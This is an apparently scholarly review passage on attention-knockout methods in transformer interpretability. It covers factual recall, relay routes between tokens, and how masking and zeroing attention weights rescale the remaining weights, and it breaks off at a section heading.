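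Removing the MLP updates is an intervention, but its effect is measured by the attributes rate, so the result has the weaknesses of vocabulary projection, as do the extraction rates under knockout. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection only approximates the information in a state, especially in early layers. They argue that this imprecision cannot explain the whole rise in the attributes rate, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

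Projection can also miss information that is present. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) recovered entities from early-layer states even when the entity's name was not among the top projected tokens. An average rank of 999.5 for the answer is therefore weak evidence that the subject's state lacked the answer in usable form. The state may represent the answer in a way that the prediction head cannot yet decode.

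A gradient method that uses neither cuts nor projection also supports the finding that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues multiplied the gradient of the answer's score by the hidden states at each layer to estimate how much each position contributed. On average, the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the network, while the tokens after the subject mattered mainly in the first few layers.

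The claim that the relation works as a query is the least secure. A head could instead bring several attributes of the subject to the last position, where another component, already influenced by the relation, raises the right one. Cutting the subject edges would lower the answer's probability in either case, so distinguishing the two requires examining the vectors that pass along those edges. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by calculating what each head adds to the recall position from the last token of the subject.

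### Other languages

Fierro and colleagues repeated the knockout on XGLM and EuroLLM, two decoder-only models trained on many languages, and on mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder. The prompts covered English and ten other languages, although XGLM and EuroLLM knew too few facts in some of them for analysis. The windows covered about 18 percent of the layers, as in the original. (The paper describes the cut as setting attention scores to zero. If this happened before the softmax it would not remove the edges, so the authors probably mean the weights.)

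The result for the subject held in all three models, and fairly consistently across languages. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject had the largest effect in the later layers. The other tokens fit the original pattern less well. In XGLM, blocking attention to them had the largest effect in the early layers, but the effect continued through the last layers. In EuroLLM and mT5, the effect peaked in the early layers and again in the late ones. Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone could not determine the path that information about the relation takes.

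Fierro and colleagues therefore used activation patching on the last token's state. One example pairs "The capital of France is" with "The language spoken in Germany is". If the state from the France prompt makes the Germany prompt produce "Berlin", it must already represent the request for a capital but not the answer "Paris". They found a range of layers where this happens. This is better evidence for the second step than the original knockout, because it shows what information the last position has received.

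In other pairs, the two prompts were in different languages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token's state represented the relation first and the output language later, just before extraction. In mT5, it represented both at about the same time. This may be because every layer of mT5's decoder can attend to the same finished encoder states, so the decoder doesn't need to collect the relation and the language in stages.

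The final step also differed in XGLM and EuroLLM, where MLPs at the last token did much of the extraction for most languages, often without an earlier extraction by attention. In English, attention dominated, as it had in GPT-2. GPT-2's MLPs still had an extraction rate of 31.3 percent, so the original account already had an exception, which was larger for most languages in the other two models.

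*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model, on 2,862 facts across six languages. The relation cut covered only informative words, marked by hand, such as "religion" in "The main religion in Thailand is", so it left out function words. With a six-layer window, both the relation cut and the subject cut caused significant drops in layers 10 to 20, and the curves for English and the other languages looked very similar. This confirms that the last token needs both the subject and the relation, but it gives less support to two separate stages, since the drops fall in the same range of layers.

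Lu and colleagues found a somewhat clearer sequence using vocabulary projection. At layer 16, the relation word or an English equivalent was the top-ranked token at the last position for 43.3 percent of English prompts and 32.7 percent of prompts in other languages. Correct English answers began to appear around layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, even when the prompt was in another language. The two stages overlap, but the relation tends to peak before the answer.

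### Do other models enrich the subject in the same way?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They zeroed the whole attention or MLP update at the last subject token over five consecutive layers, rather than cutting edges between positions, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were close in meaning to known facts about the subject. The study therefore tests enrichment and provides little evidence about the route from the subject to the last position.

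In most GPT models, removing early MLP updates caused the large drop that Geva and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, removing early attention updates also caused a large drop. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

Their intervention can't establish that on its own. Zeroing the attention update at "Music" removes any fact that the heads' weights supply, but it also stops information about the previous token, "Beats", from reaching "Music". Without the full name, later MLPs could not retrieve facts about the company even if they stored all of them. Choe and colleagues consider differences in how the models split subjects into tokens a possible cause. Cutting only the edges between subject tokens would test this explanation more specifically.

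*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a result that points to such a division of labour in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring hidden activity at the subject tokens recovered 0.24 of the effect for attention in layer 0, 0.78 for MLPs 1 to 8, and 0.94 for both together. The early MLPs seem to work best with information that attention has already brought to the subject.

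### Relation tokens

Geva and colleagues say much more about what the subject contributes than about the relation. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, but added noise to the relation tokens instead of the subject. The last relation token mattered far more than any other position. Using vocabulary projection, they found that tokens related to the relation accumulate at that position from the first layer to the middle-late layers, mostly through MLPs.

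Liu and colleagues infer that the model extracts the answer from this relational knowledge, in which case the relation would do more than act as a query. However, the last relation token in their analysis is also the last token of the prompt. That position can attend to the subject in every layer, so candidate answers there may come from the subject, the relation or both. Blocking attention to the subject while tracking these candidates would help separate the two sources.

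### The same route for wrong answers

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to wrong answers. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is strongly but misleadingly associated with Obama. Other wrong answers are more like guesses about people the model has learned little about.

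They separated these cases by blocking attention from the subject tokens and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. They counted a wrong answer as associated with the subject if the divergence exceeded the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Blocking the edges from the subject to the last token over a five-layer window produced much the same pattern for correct answers and associated errors, and a weaker effect for unassociated errors. This knockout result is nearly circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used masked attention to define the groups. An error counted as associated only if the initial masking affected it more strongly than it affected the average correct answer.

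As independent evidence, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, which was also highly disruptive for both correct answers and associated errors. Results on Mistral-7B were similar. A large drop after blocking information flow from the subject is therefore a sign that the model relied on what it associates with the subject, which can happen whether the answer is true or false.

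### When the prompt contains the answer

A chatbot with a search tool often receives text that states the answer, so it can answer without recalling the fact from its parameters. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) examined this case in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, using Llama-2 7B and the smaller Phi-2. They had GPT-4 write a short context for each of 1,209 factual questions, with the answer appearing exactly once.

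Cutting the last token's edges to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5 percent in both Llama-2 and Phi-2. Cutting its edges to the answer in the context lowered it by about 20 percent in Llama-2 and 25 percent in Phi-2. The subject route, which is so important in GPT-2, is evidently not a fixed part of answering factual questions, and the model uses it less when it can take the answer from the text.

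Wadhwa and colleagues' claim that the last token relies solely on the context is stronger than their results support. Blocking attention to the token that states the answer lowers the answer's probability by only 20 to 25 percent, which leaves most of the probability unexplained. The context may also name the subject again, so the model could still draw on that mention when attention to the subject in the question is blocked. The result shows that the model no longer needs the question's subject, but not that it has stopped using what it knows.

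In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) came to a similar view of where the answer comes from while studying whether a model can keep facts about its user as stored activations. In a test on facts stated in the prompt, the model took the value, such as a dog's name, from the position where the user had stated it, and the subject's position held no copy of it.

### Questions with two steps

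To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues studied such two-step questions in six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since answering those correctly would not require both steps.

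To find the intermediate entity, they inserted hidden states into a second prompt that makes the model describe the entity they represent. This method recovered the intermediate entity (Lennon in the example) at the first subject ("Imagine") in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly from early layers. In the 32-layer LLaMA 2 7B, on questions the model got right, the intermediate entity first appeared at that position at layer 9 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last position around layer 16. The first step looks like subject enrichment, except that the model adds the subject of the next fact to the "Imagine" position.

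Biran and colleagues then used attention knockout to test the connection between the two positions. They blocked the last token from attending to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers and counted a window as critical if the model no longer gave the right answer. If the model had already answered wrongly, any change in the generated text counted. They detected information passing between the positions in 71 to 97 percent of cases, mainly in the middle layers. These percentages also include cases that only one of two decoding methods detected, so they do not measure how often the knockout alone changed the answer.

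When the models answered correctly, MLPs at the last position promoted the final answer more often than attention did (69 versus 29 percent in LLaMA 2 13B). As in the multilingual models, MLPs had a larger role in the final step than the original account gives them.

The timing suggests why models fail at some of these questions even when they can recall each fact separately. If Lennon appears only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge about Lennon's spouse. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a state from a later layer and inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, so the model processed it again. For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has hundreds of possible pairs, so any single fixed pair would succeed less often.

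## Direct and indirect routes between two tokens

Information from a source can still reach a reader after the edges between them are cut. If "by" cannot attend to "Music" in some layers, information about the company can still cross that edge in other layers or arrive through "owned". A relay token is a position, such as "owned", that picks up information in one layer and passes it on in a later one.

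Geva and colleagues list this problem, which they call "information leakage", as a limitation of their method. They mention only information that crossed in earlier layers, but information can also cross in later layers or through relay tokens.

### Counting the routes

To see how many routes a cut can miss, suppose a model has three layers and three positions, in this order: a source A, a relay R and a last token B. In each layer, information can stay at its position through the residual stream or cross one attention edge to a later position. MLPs and normalization add no routes, so *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (2026) leaves them out of its graph of information flow.

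Six routes lead from A's embedding to B's final state. Three are direct:

- A to B in layer 1
- A to B in layer 2
- A to B in layer 3

Three go through the relay:

- A to R in layer 1, then R to B in layer 2
- A to R in layer 1, then R to B in layer 3
- A to R in layer 2, then R to B in layer 3

A relayed route needs two layers, because R can only pass on what it received in an earlier layer. A matrix gives the same total. Put a 1 wherever information can move from a column's position to a row's position in one layer, with the diagonal standing for information that stays put, and multiply the matrix by itself once per layer:

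$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}^{3}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\3&1&0\\6&3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry at the bottom left is the number of routes from A to B, counting all the heads of a layer as one edge.

| Edges cut | Direct routes left | Relayed routes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A to B, layer 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A to B, all layers | 0 | 3 |
| R to B, all layers | 3 | 0 |
| A to B and A to R, layers 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
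| A to B and A to R, layers 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A to B and A to R, all layers | 0 | 0 |

Cutting every direct edge leaves half the routes open. The table also shows that early layers matter more for relayed routes. Blocking all attention to A in layers 1 and 2 leaves one route open, while blocking it in layers 2 and 3 leaves three.

With $L$ layers and $m$ positions between source and reader, the number of routes is

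$$\binom{L+m}{m+1},$$

and only $L$ of them are direct. From "Music" to "by" there are two positions in between, so GPT-2 with its 48 layers has 19,600 routes, of which 48 are direct. Most of these routes probably carry next to nothing, since information on a relayed route has to pass through at least two attention weights, and many weights are tiny. The count therefore says nothing about how much information goes each way. It does show that a direct-edge cut leaves almost all the possible routes open, so an experimenter needs evidence before assuming that they don't matter.

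*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls the set of all indirect paths between two tokens the "runway". It argues that the receiving token's attention to the source token controls only the direct path. Information from the runway arrives mixed into the states of other tokens, so the receiving token could give the source zero attention weight in every layer and still depend on it.

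### Grammatical number in BERT

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of route a year before attention knockout got its name. It studied how BERT, a 12-layer encoder, makes a verb agree with its subject. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. In "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", it should prefer "goes" to "go" in the gap, so the information that "boy" is singular has to reach the position of the missing verb. The test sentences came from Wikipedia.

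Lasri and colleagues made two cuts, each over every possible range of consecutive layers. (They set attention weights to zero after the softmax instead of masking the scores.)

| Cut | Drop in agreement accuracy | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The verb position's attention to the noun | about 10% | 6 to 10 are enough for nearly the full effect |
| Every position's attention to the noun | up to about 40% | largest for 2 to 8 |

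Either cut had almost no effect when it covered a single layer.

The second cut does far more damage than the first, which suggests that the noun's number also reaches the verb position through other tokens. If it arrived only by direct attention to the noun, the two cuts would do about the same damage. The layers also fit this explanation, since information has to move from the noun to an intermediate token before it can move from there to the verb position. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the transfer takes place between layers 3 and 8, and that most of the information goes through other tokens.

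The second cut also removes many more edges than the first, including the noun's edge to itself, and changes the states of all the words in the sentence, so some of the 40 percent could come from general damage. Blocking all attention to a different word, such as "movies", would help estimate how much.

A separate experiment in the same work supports the relay account without cutting any edges. Lasri and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell singular from plural using the hidden state, and repeatedly removed the directions the classifiers relied on until none could detect grammatical number. Removing these directions at the noun lowered agreement accuracy by 22 to 32 percentage points up to layer 6, by 9 points at layer 7 and by 4 at layer 8. Removing them at the verb position lowered accuracy by at most 1 point from layer 1 to layer 8, then by 9 points at layer 9 and 29 at layer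 10. Removing the same number of random directions had little or no effect.

At layer 8, the model could lose the number at either position with little harm. Other words may hold the number at that depth, or both positions may hold a copy, so that the verb position can get it from the noun again in a later layer if its own copy is lost. The edge cuts help decide between these explanations. Blocking the verb position from attending to the noun reduces performance by only about 10 percent, so relays must be able to supply the number in most sentences.

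Lasri and colleagues also found that cuts over several layers did less damage when more words separated the noun and the verb. They connect this with the fact that many heads tend to attend to nearby tokens. A longer gap also contains more tokens that could relay the information, though their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Label words as relays

An experimenter can test each of the two steps in a relay. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for in-context learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve a new one. For sentiment, each example is a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive" or "Sentiment: Negative". They hypothesized that information from the example text collects at the label words ("Positive", "Negative") in early layers and moves from there to the last position in later layers.

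For the gathering step, they blocked the label words from attending to anything before them, in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking the first five layers changed the output substantially. Blocking the last five hardly changed it, and the effect was still negligible when they extended the block to more layers. Blocking randomly chosen non-label words also hardly changed the output. A larger model, LLaMA-33B, showed a similar pattern with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B".

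They measured whether the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most probable words overlapped with the original five. The second measure detects changes even when the label stays the same. In one news example, the label remained "World" after the early cut, but the top five words changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a group that included a line break, "The" and "Google".

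After the early cut, the last position could still attend directly to the example text in every layer, and the label words could attend to it from layer 6 onwards. These routes evidently did not make up for the loss, so the information the label words normally gather in the first five layers mattered.

The comparison with the last five layers is uneven because information gathered by a label word must still reach the last position in a later layer. In a 48-layer model, information can move into a given label word and then on to the last position through 1,128 different pairs of layers. Blocking the first step in layers 1 to 5 removes 225 of these pairs, while blocking it in layers 44 to 48 removes 10. A late cut would therefore do little even if the label words gathered information at the same rate in every layer. The longer late cuts are better evidence that the gathering is mostly over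 by then.

Wang and colleagues tested the reading step using correlation, without blocking the edges from the label words to the last position. In deep layers, the attention that the last position gives to each label word predicts the model's output fairly well, with an AUC of nearly 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). Attention weights don't show what information the model takes from a source, so this is weaker evidence than blocking the edges would provide.

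Another of their experiments tested both steps together. From the examples, they kept only the hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", so the new input could draw on the example text only through these positions.

| States kept along with the formatting | GPT-2 XL, accuracy (%) | GPT-J, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples, nothing discarded | 51.9 | 56.8 |
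| Label words | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Random other words | 40.0 | 31.5 |
| Best of 20 random sets of other words | 41.7 | 52.3 |

In GPT-J, the label and formatting words carry almost everything the model needs for these tasks, but in GPT-2 XL they leave a gap of about 7 points. The best random set of words in GPT-J comes within about 3 points of the label words, so other words can also work as relays.

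### Relays that compute something

A relay can change the form of the information it passes on. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* examines a six-layer model with one head per layer, trained to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then gives the goal and the root. The model must name the nodes on the path from the root to the goal, and it produced the exact path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees.

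At the last position, the model starts from the goal and climbs the tree one level per layer. The first layer prepares the edge list, so the model can climb five levels in the remaining five layers. For longer paths, it also climbs in parallel at other positions, called register tokens, which are tokens such as commas or tokens whose content the model has already copied elsewhere. At each register token, the model starts climbing from some node before the prompt has named the goal. If a register token holds the path from A to B and the last position holds the path from B to the goal, the final layers can join the two.

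The researchers used attention knockout to find which register tokens mattered for a given prompt, blocking the last position from attending to them in the final two layers. They then tested what these tokens contained by replacing their states after layer 4 with states from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little at five, and a significant effect on longer ones. Averaging over all prompts would have understated the tokens' importance as relays for long paths. The effect on long paths was only partial because the model can fall back on looking one step ahead and favouring nodes that are not dead ends.

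If the last position were blocked from attending to the edge list in those final layers, it could still receive path segments already computed at the register tokens. To detect this indirect route, the experimenter has to block attention from the last position to the register tokens.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a relay of this kind in vision-language models. At a token that names a shape, the model computes where to look in the image. It uses this result only at a later colon, where it reads a letter from the image. Sixteen attention heads carry the result from the shape token to the colon. Blocking attention from the colon to the text in these heads left the original answer unchanged in only 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent for the same number of random heads in the same layers.

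Information can also travel through several relays together. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) looks at words that a tokenizer has split into several pieces, and at how information about the first piece reaches the last. The study scores how well the last position has put the word together. Corrupting all the pieces in between lowered this score by up to 9 percent in three-token words and up to 21 percent in five-token words, yet each individual piece mattered less in the longer words. Testing relays one at a time would therefore underestimate their combined contribution.

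### Cutting more layers, and what it costs

Researchers usually deal with leakage by cutting the same edges in several layers. Geva and colleagues compared windows of 1 to 21 layers. In GPT-2, blocking the last position's attention to the relation tokens in a single layer caused no significant change. That result alone might have suggested that the last position didn't need those tokens, but blocking attention across wider windows showed that it did.

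Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may process the critical information from the relation across multiple layers. Each layer might add a different part, so that losing one part has little effect. Alternatively, several layers might carry the same information, so that any one can replace another. Both explanations fit the single-layer result and a drop with a wider window.

One drawback of wider windows is that the drop grows simply because the cut removes more of the computation. Geva and colleagues expected this, since a model that loses more edges is less able to put its input in context. A larger drop at 21 layers than at 9 therefore does not by itself indicate that the extra layers carry information about the subject or relation.

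The other drawback of wider windows is that they make it harder to tell which layers carry the information, and this problem is severe in the widest ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, any two complete 21-layer windows share at least 14 layers.

Widening the window also doesn't stop relay tokens from attending to the source in every layer. Geva and colleagues respond to the leakage problem by saying that they aimed to find critical edges, and that an edge is critical if removing it hurts the prediction, whether or not information leaks elsewhere. This is right for the drops they found, but it doesn't cover cuts that have no effect, because leakage could be the reason.

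### Cutting from the first layer or from the last

Cumulative cuts deal with the problem of location differently. *Progressive Cramming* applies them to an artificial token whose embedding was optimized until a frozen model could reproduce a long text from it. Putting this token before the original text made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, fell from about 62 percent to about 40 percent. The token also drew 20 to 60 percent of the attention in certain layers, which made those layers a plausible cause of the drop.

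The researchers blocked attention to the token in three ways and measured both HellaSwag accuracy and how well the model could still reproduce the text:

| Layers blocked | HellaSwag accuracy | Reproduction of the text |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Same or slightly better | Much worse |
| One of the late layers with the most attention | Little change | Little change |
| From the first layer forward | Back to normal after the first several layers | Worse with each added layer |
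| From the last layer backward | Stays low until the cut reaches the early layers | Not the basis for locating the harm |

The harm persists under the cumulative backward cut, where other positions can attend to the token only in early layers, so early attention is enough to cause it. The harm disappears under the cumulative forward cut, where they can attend to the token only in later layers, so late attention is not enough. The heavy attention in late layers therefore results from the problem and does not cause it. The same asymmetry appeared in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

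This reading works because the researchers blocked attention to the token generally, not only from the last position. If they had blocked only the last position's attention to the token, from a middle layer to the end, text positions could have picked up information from the token in the early layers and passed it to the last position much later. A lasting effect would then have been compatible with either early direct attention or a relay whose second step came after the block began.

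The early-layer result also differs from the results in GPT-2 and BERT, where cutting a single layer had little effect. Here, cutting one early layer damaged reproduction even though the model could still attend to the token in all the others. Layers are often redundant, but this depends on the task and the token.

### What each kind of cut measures

A direct-edge cut measures how much the output depends on the reader attending to the source in the chosen layers while every other route stays open. A drop means the other routes could not fully replace what the cut removed. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, where they write that cutting the answer position's attention to a question isolates the direct read-out, not total access to the question.

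Isolating the source means blocking all other positions from attending to it. If the block covers every layer, no information about the source token can leave its position, so the knockout measures the token's total effect on the output through all routes. The cumulative KV knockout in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* came close to this. The language-switching signal never recovered, even when the intervention reached all 32 layers, because no intermediate position could have received the signal once the triggers' values were zero at every layer.

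But isolation is less precise. It doesn't show which position needed the source, and it changes the states of all the tokens that would normally attend to the source, so more of the effect may be general damage. If isolation covers only some layers, information that left the source in earlier layers can still travel between the other positions.

An experimenter can also cut only the edges into the suspected relays. *Back to the Question* does this with questions that Qwen2.5-VL gets wrong when five irrelevant images accompany the relevant one. Information from the irrelevant images could reach the answer through the relevant image or through the text. Blocking attention between images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 10 percent of the wrong answers but made 57 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. Blocking the text from attending to the irrelevant images in the same layers corrected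 47 percent of the wrong answers and made 5 percent of the previously correct ones wrong.

The text seems to be the more important route, but it includes the position that produces the answer. If the cut included that position, the 47 percent reflects both relayed and direct routes. The study also defines a cut from the irrelevant images to the answer position alone, which tests the direct route. With five irrelevant images present, that position gives images only about 5 percent of its attention on average, so a large direct contribution is less likely but still possible.

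Subtracting the effect of cutting the direct edges from the effect of isolating the source gives the relays' share only if the routes contribute independently. In BERT, this subtraction would assign 30 of the 40 percent to relays. Suppose the direct edge and a relay each deliver a full copy of the noun's number. Cutting either one then has no effect, while isolating the noun removes the information completely, so subtraction would attribute the whole effect to the relay. Now suppose each route delivers a different part of the information and the model needs both. Cutting the direct edges alone then impairs the model as much as isolation does, so the relay's share comes out as zero even though the model can't do without it. Cutting only the relayed route distinguishes these cases, because it has no effect in the first and the same effect as isolation in the second.

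## What happens to the remaining attention weights

A cut stops the reading position from attending to the blocked position, and the softmax then rescales the remaining weights in the row, so the reading position attends more strongly to all the others. Either effect could change the model's answer. Some other ways of removing a source avoid increasing the remaining weights.

### How the rescaling works

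Take one head, one reading position $t$ and a set $C$ of sources to cut. Let $m$ be the attention mass on those sources, $u$ the weighted mean of their value vectors, and $v$ (without an index) the weighted mean of the value vectors at the kept sources:

$$m=\sum_{i\in C}a_{ti},\qquad u=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in C}a_{ti}v_i,\qquad v=\frac{1}{1-m}\sum_{i\notin C}a_{ti}v_i.$$

Before the cut, the head's average is $mu+(1-m)v$. The same output matrix multiplies the head's average whatever the intervention, so the derivation can leave the matrix out.

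Masking the scores turns the exponentials of the cut sources into zeros. The kept sources retain their exponentials, but the softmax now divides them by a smaller sum:

$$a'_{ti}=\frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j\notin C}e^{s_{tj}}}=\frac{a_{ti}}{1-m}.$$

The new average is $v$, a change of $m(v-u)$. If the experimenter instead sets the cut weights to zero after the softmax and leaves the rest of the row unchanged, the average becomes $(1-m)v$, a change of $-mu$. Setting the cut sources' value vectors to zero for that reader gives the same result, since a weight times a zero vector is zero.

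The outputs of the two methods differ by $mv$, the amplification of the kept messages. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives the same relation for masks in general, showing that minus infinities inside the softmax are equivalent to zeros outside it, up to a normalization factor. *SpargeAttention2* (2026), which speeds up attention by skipping some sources, splits the resulting error into a "dropped error" ($mu$ in this notation) and a "renormalization error" ($-mv$).

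*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which removes attention to chosen steps in a model's written reasoning, describes the effect on the other weights as "just a renormalization". This is correct as algebra, and the kept sources do retain their proportions to one another. But the factor can be large:

| Attention mass on the cut sources | Factor for every kept source |
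|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

Each head has its own $m$, so a cut in all heads amplifies the remaining weights much more in some heads than in others. A head that gave the source no weight doesn't change. These formulas also assume that the states entering the layer are the same as they would be without the knockout. When the knockout covers a window of layers, the first cut changes the reader's state, so the next layer computes different queries and $m$ can change.

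### A row with three sources

Suppose a token position gives an attention weight of 0.80 to the first token, 0.15 to the subject and 0.05 to the rest of the prompt. Blocking its attention to the subject raises the first token's weight to $0.80/0.85\approx0.94$ and the rest of the prompt's to $0.05/0.85\approx0.06$. The first token gains most of the freed weight because it already had most of the remaining weight.

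The effect on the head's output depends on the value vectors. Suppose these are $(0,0)$ for the first token, $(4,0)$ for the subject, and $(0,4)$ for the rest. The first token is then an attention sink, a position that receives much attention but has a small value vector. The intact head produces $(0.60,\,0.20)$. Masking the subject gives $(0,\,0.24)$, and zeroing its weight gives $(0,\,0.20)$. The two methods nearly agree because most of the freed weight goes to the first token, whose value vector is zero.

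If the first token instead has the value $(4,0)$, the same as the subject's, the intact head produces $(3.80,\,0.20)$. Masking the subject gives $(3.76,\,0.24)$, while zeroing its weight gives $(3.20,\,0.20)$. Zeroing now changes the output by 0.60, about twelve times as much as masking, because renormalization moves most of the subject's weight to the first token, which has the same value. Masking a source can therefore have a small effect even when that source contributes a lot, if the remaining sources carry similar content.

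Rescaling has a larger effect when a cut leaves only a few sources open. If only the subject stays open in this row, its weight rises from 0.15 to 1, so its contribution becomes 6.7 times as large. This matters for the extraction rate that Geva and colleagues measured while the last position of GPT-2 could attend only to itself and the last subject token. The rescaling factor differs between heads, so the cut also changes each head's share of the attention update, which can change the token that the update ranks first. A common factor would leave that token the same. The test measures what these two positions can supply when they receive all the attention, which may be more than they supply at their normal weights.

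### When masking is the smaller disturbance

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, derive the two changes in a study of how many tokens a language model needs to attend to. Masking changes the head's average less than zeroing when $\|u-v\|<\|u\|$. Squaring both sides turns this into

$$2\,u\cdot v>\|v\|^2.$$

Masking changes the output less than zeroing does when the mean of the kept sources, $v$, points in a similar direction to the mean of the cut sources, $u$, and is not too long. If $u$ and $v$ are equal, masking changes nothing, while zeroing still shrinks the output by the fraction $m$. If they are perpendicular, masking changes the output more than zeroing does, unless $v$ is zero.

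Zeroing and masking also differ in how they affect a component shared by all the value vectors. If the same vector $b$ is added to every value, zeroing subtracts an additional $mb$ from the output, while the change from masking stays the same. Zeroing therefore removes part of a component that carries no information about any particular source but that the model may have learned to depend on.

The size of the change inside the head doesn't determine how much the model's final output changes. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking and value zeroing of the marker at the beginning of the input, in a model that produces robot actions by removing noise step by step. Masking changed the final action less than value zeroing did from all 15 starting states. This can't generally be because the renormalized sources reconstructed the marker's missing contribution, since masking changed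 the attention output more on average (5.67, compared with 2.96 for value zeroing). The later computation evidently turned the larger local change into a smaller change in the action.

Those averages exclude reading positions where any head put more than 99.99 percent of its attention on the marker, because renormalizing there would divide the remaining weights by less than 0.0001 and make the result numerically unstable.

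### Deletion and renormalization in language models

Mudarisov and colleagues also measured how much the choice matters in trained models. At every reading position, in every head and layer, they kept only the $N$ highest-ranked sources, ranked either by attention weight or by contribution, which is the weight times the length of the value vector. They either left the kept sources' weights unchanged, which they call deletion, or rescaled them to sum to one. They looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the model's average loss on ordinary text within 5 or 10 percent of the intact model's.

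| Model and ranking | Deletion, 5% | Renormalization, 5% | Deletion, 10% | Renormalization, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, weight | 33 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, contribution | 31 | 24 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-7B, weight | 226 | 7 | 206 | 4 |
| Gemma-7B, contribution | 227 | 11 | 205 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B, weight | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, contribution | 14 | 14 | 9 | 11 |

On texts of 1,024 tokens, Gemma-7B needed more than 200 sources per row with deletion but only 7 with renormalization at the same tolerance. Most of the additional sources seem to have mattered more for the size of the weighted sum than for their individual content. They still cannot be called irrelevant, because the renormalized version allows a 5 percent increase in loss. Gemma-2-9B, a later model from the same family, needed only 12 sources with deletion, so Gemma-7B's extreme result is not typical even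 of related models.

Renormalization doesn't always help. For Mistral-7B, with sources ranked by contribution and a 10 percent tolerance, the number of sources rose from 9 to 11. The records do not confirm that the two versions used the same documents, which might explain such a small difference but can hardly explain a fall from 226 to 7.

The choice of method can also change a conclusion about long prompts. In a second experiment, the models had to answer a question from one stated fact, with or without about 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text around it. Mudarisov and colleagues ranked the sources by weight and counted how many were needed to keep the average increase in the loss on the answer within 0.10. With deletion, the irrelevant text raised this number from 64 to 760 in Gemma-7B and from 32 to 64 in Qwen-2.5-7B. With renormalization, the number stayed at 32 in Gemma-7B and 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

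Deleting weights without rescaling the rest makes these models appear to need many more sources to find the same fact in a longer text. Renormalizing the retained weights to sum to one removes much of that growth, but not in every case. Even with renormalization, Mistral-7B went from 8 to 16 sources, and Gemma-7B went from 8 to 32 when the researchers allowed a larger loss increase of 0.20. The intact models also answered less well with the added text, so the counts for the longer text reflect only the sources needed to preserve that weaker performance.

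These experiments remove low-ranked sources throughout the model, whereas attention knockout removes chosen edges in chosen layers. They show that the renormalization effect can be large enough to dominate a result, but not how large it is in any particular knockout experiment.

### Value zeroing

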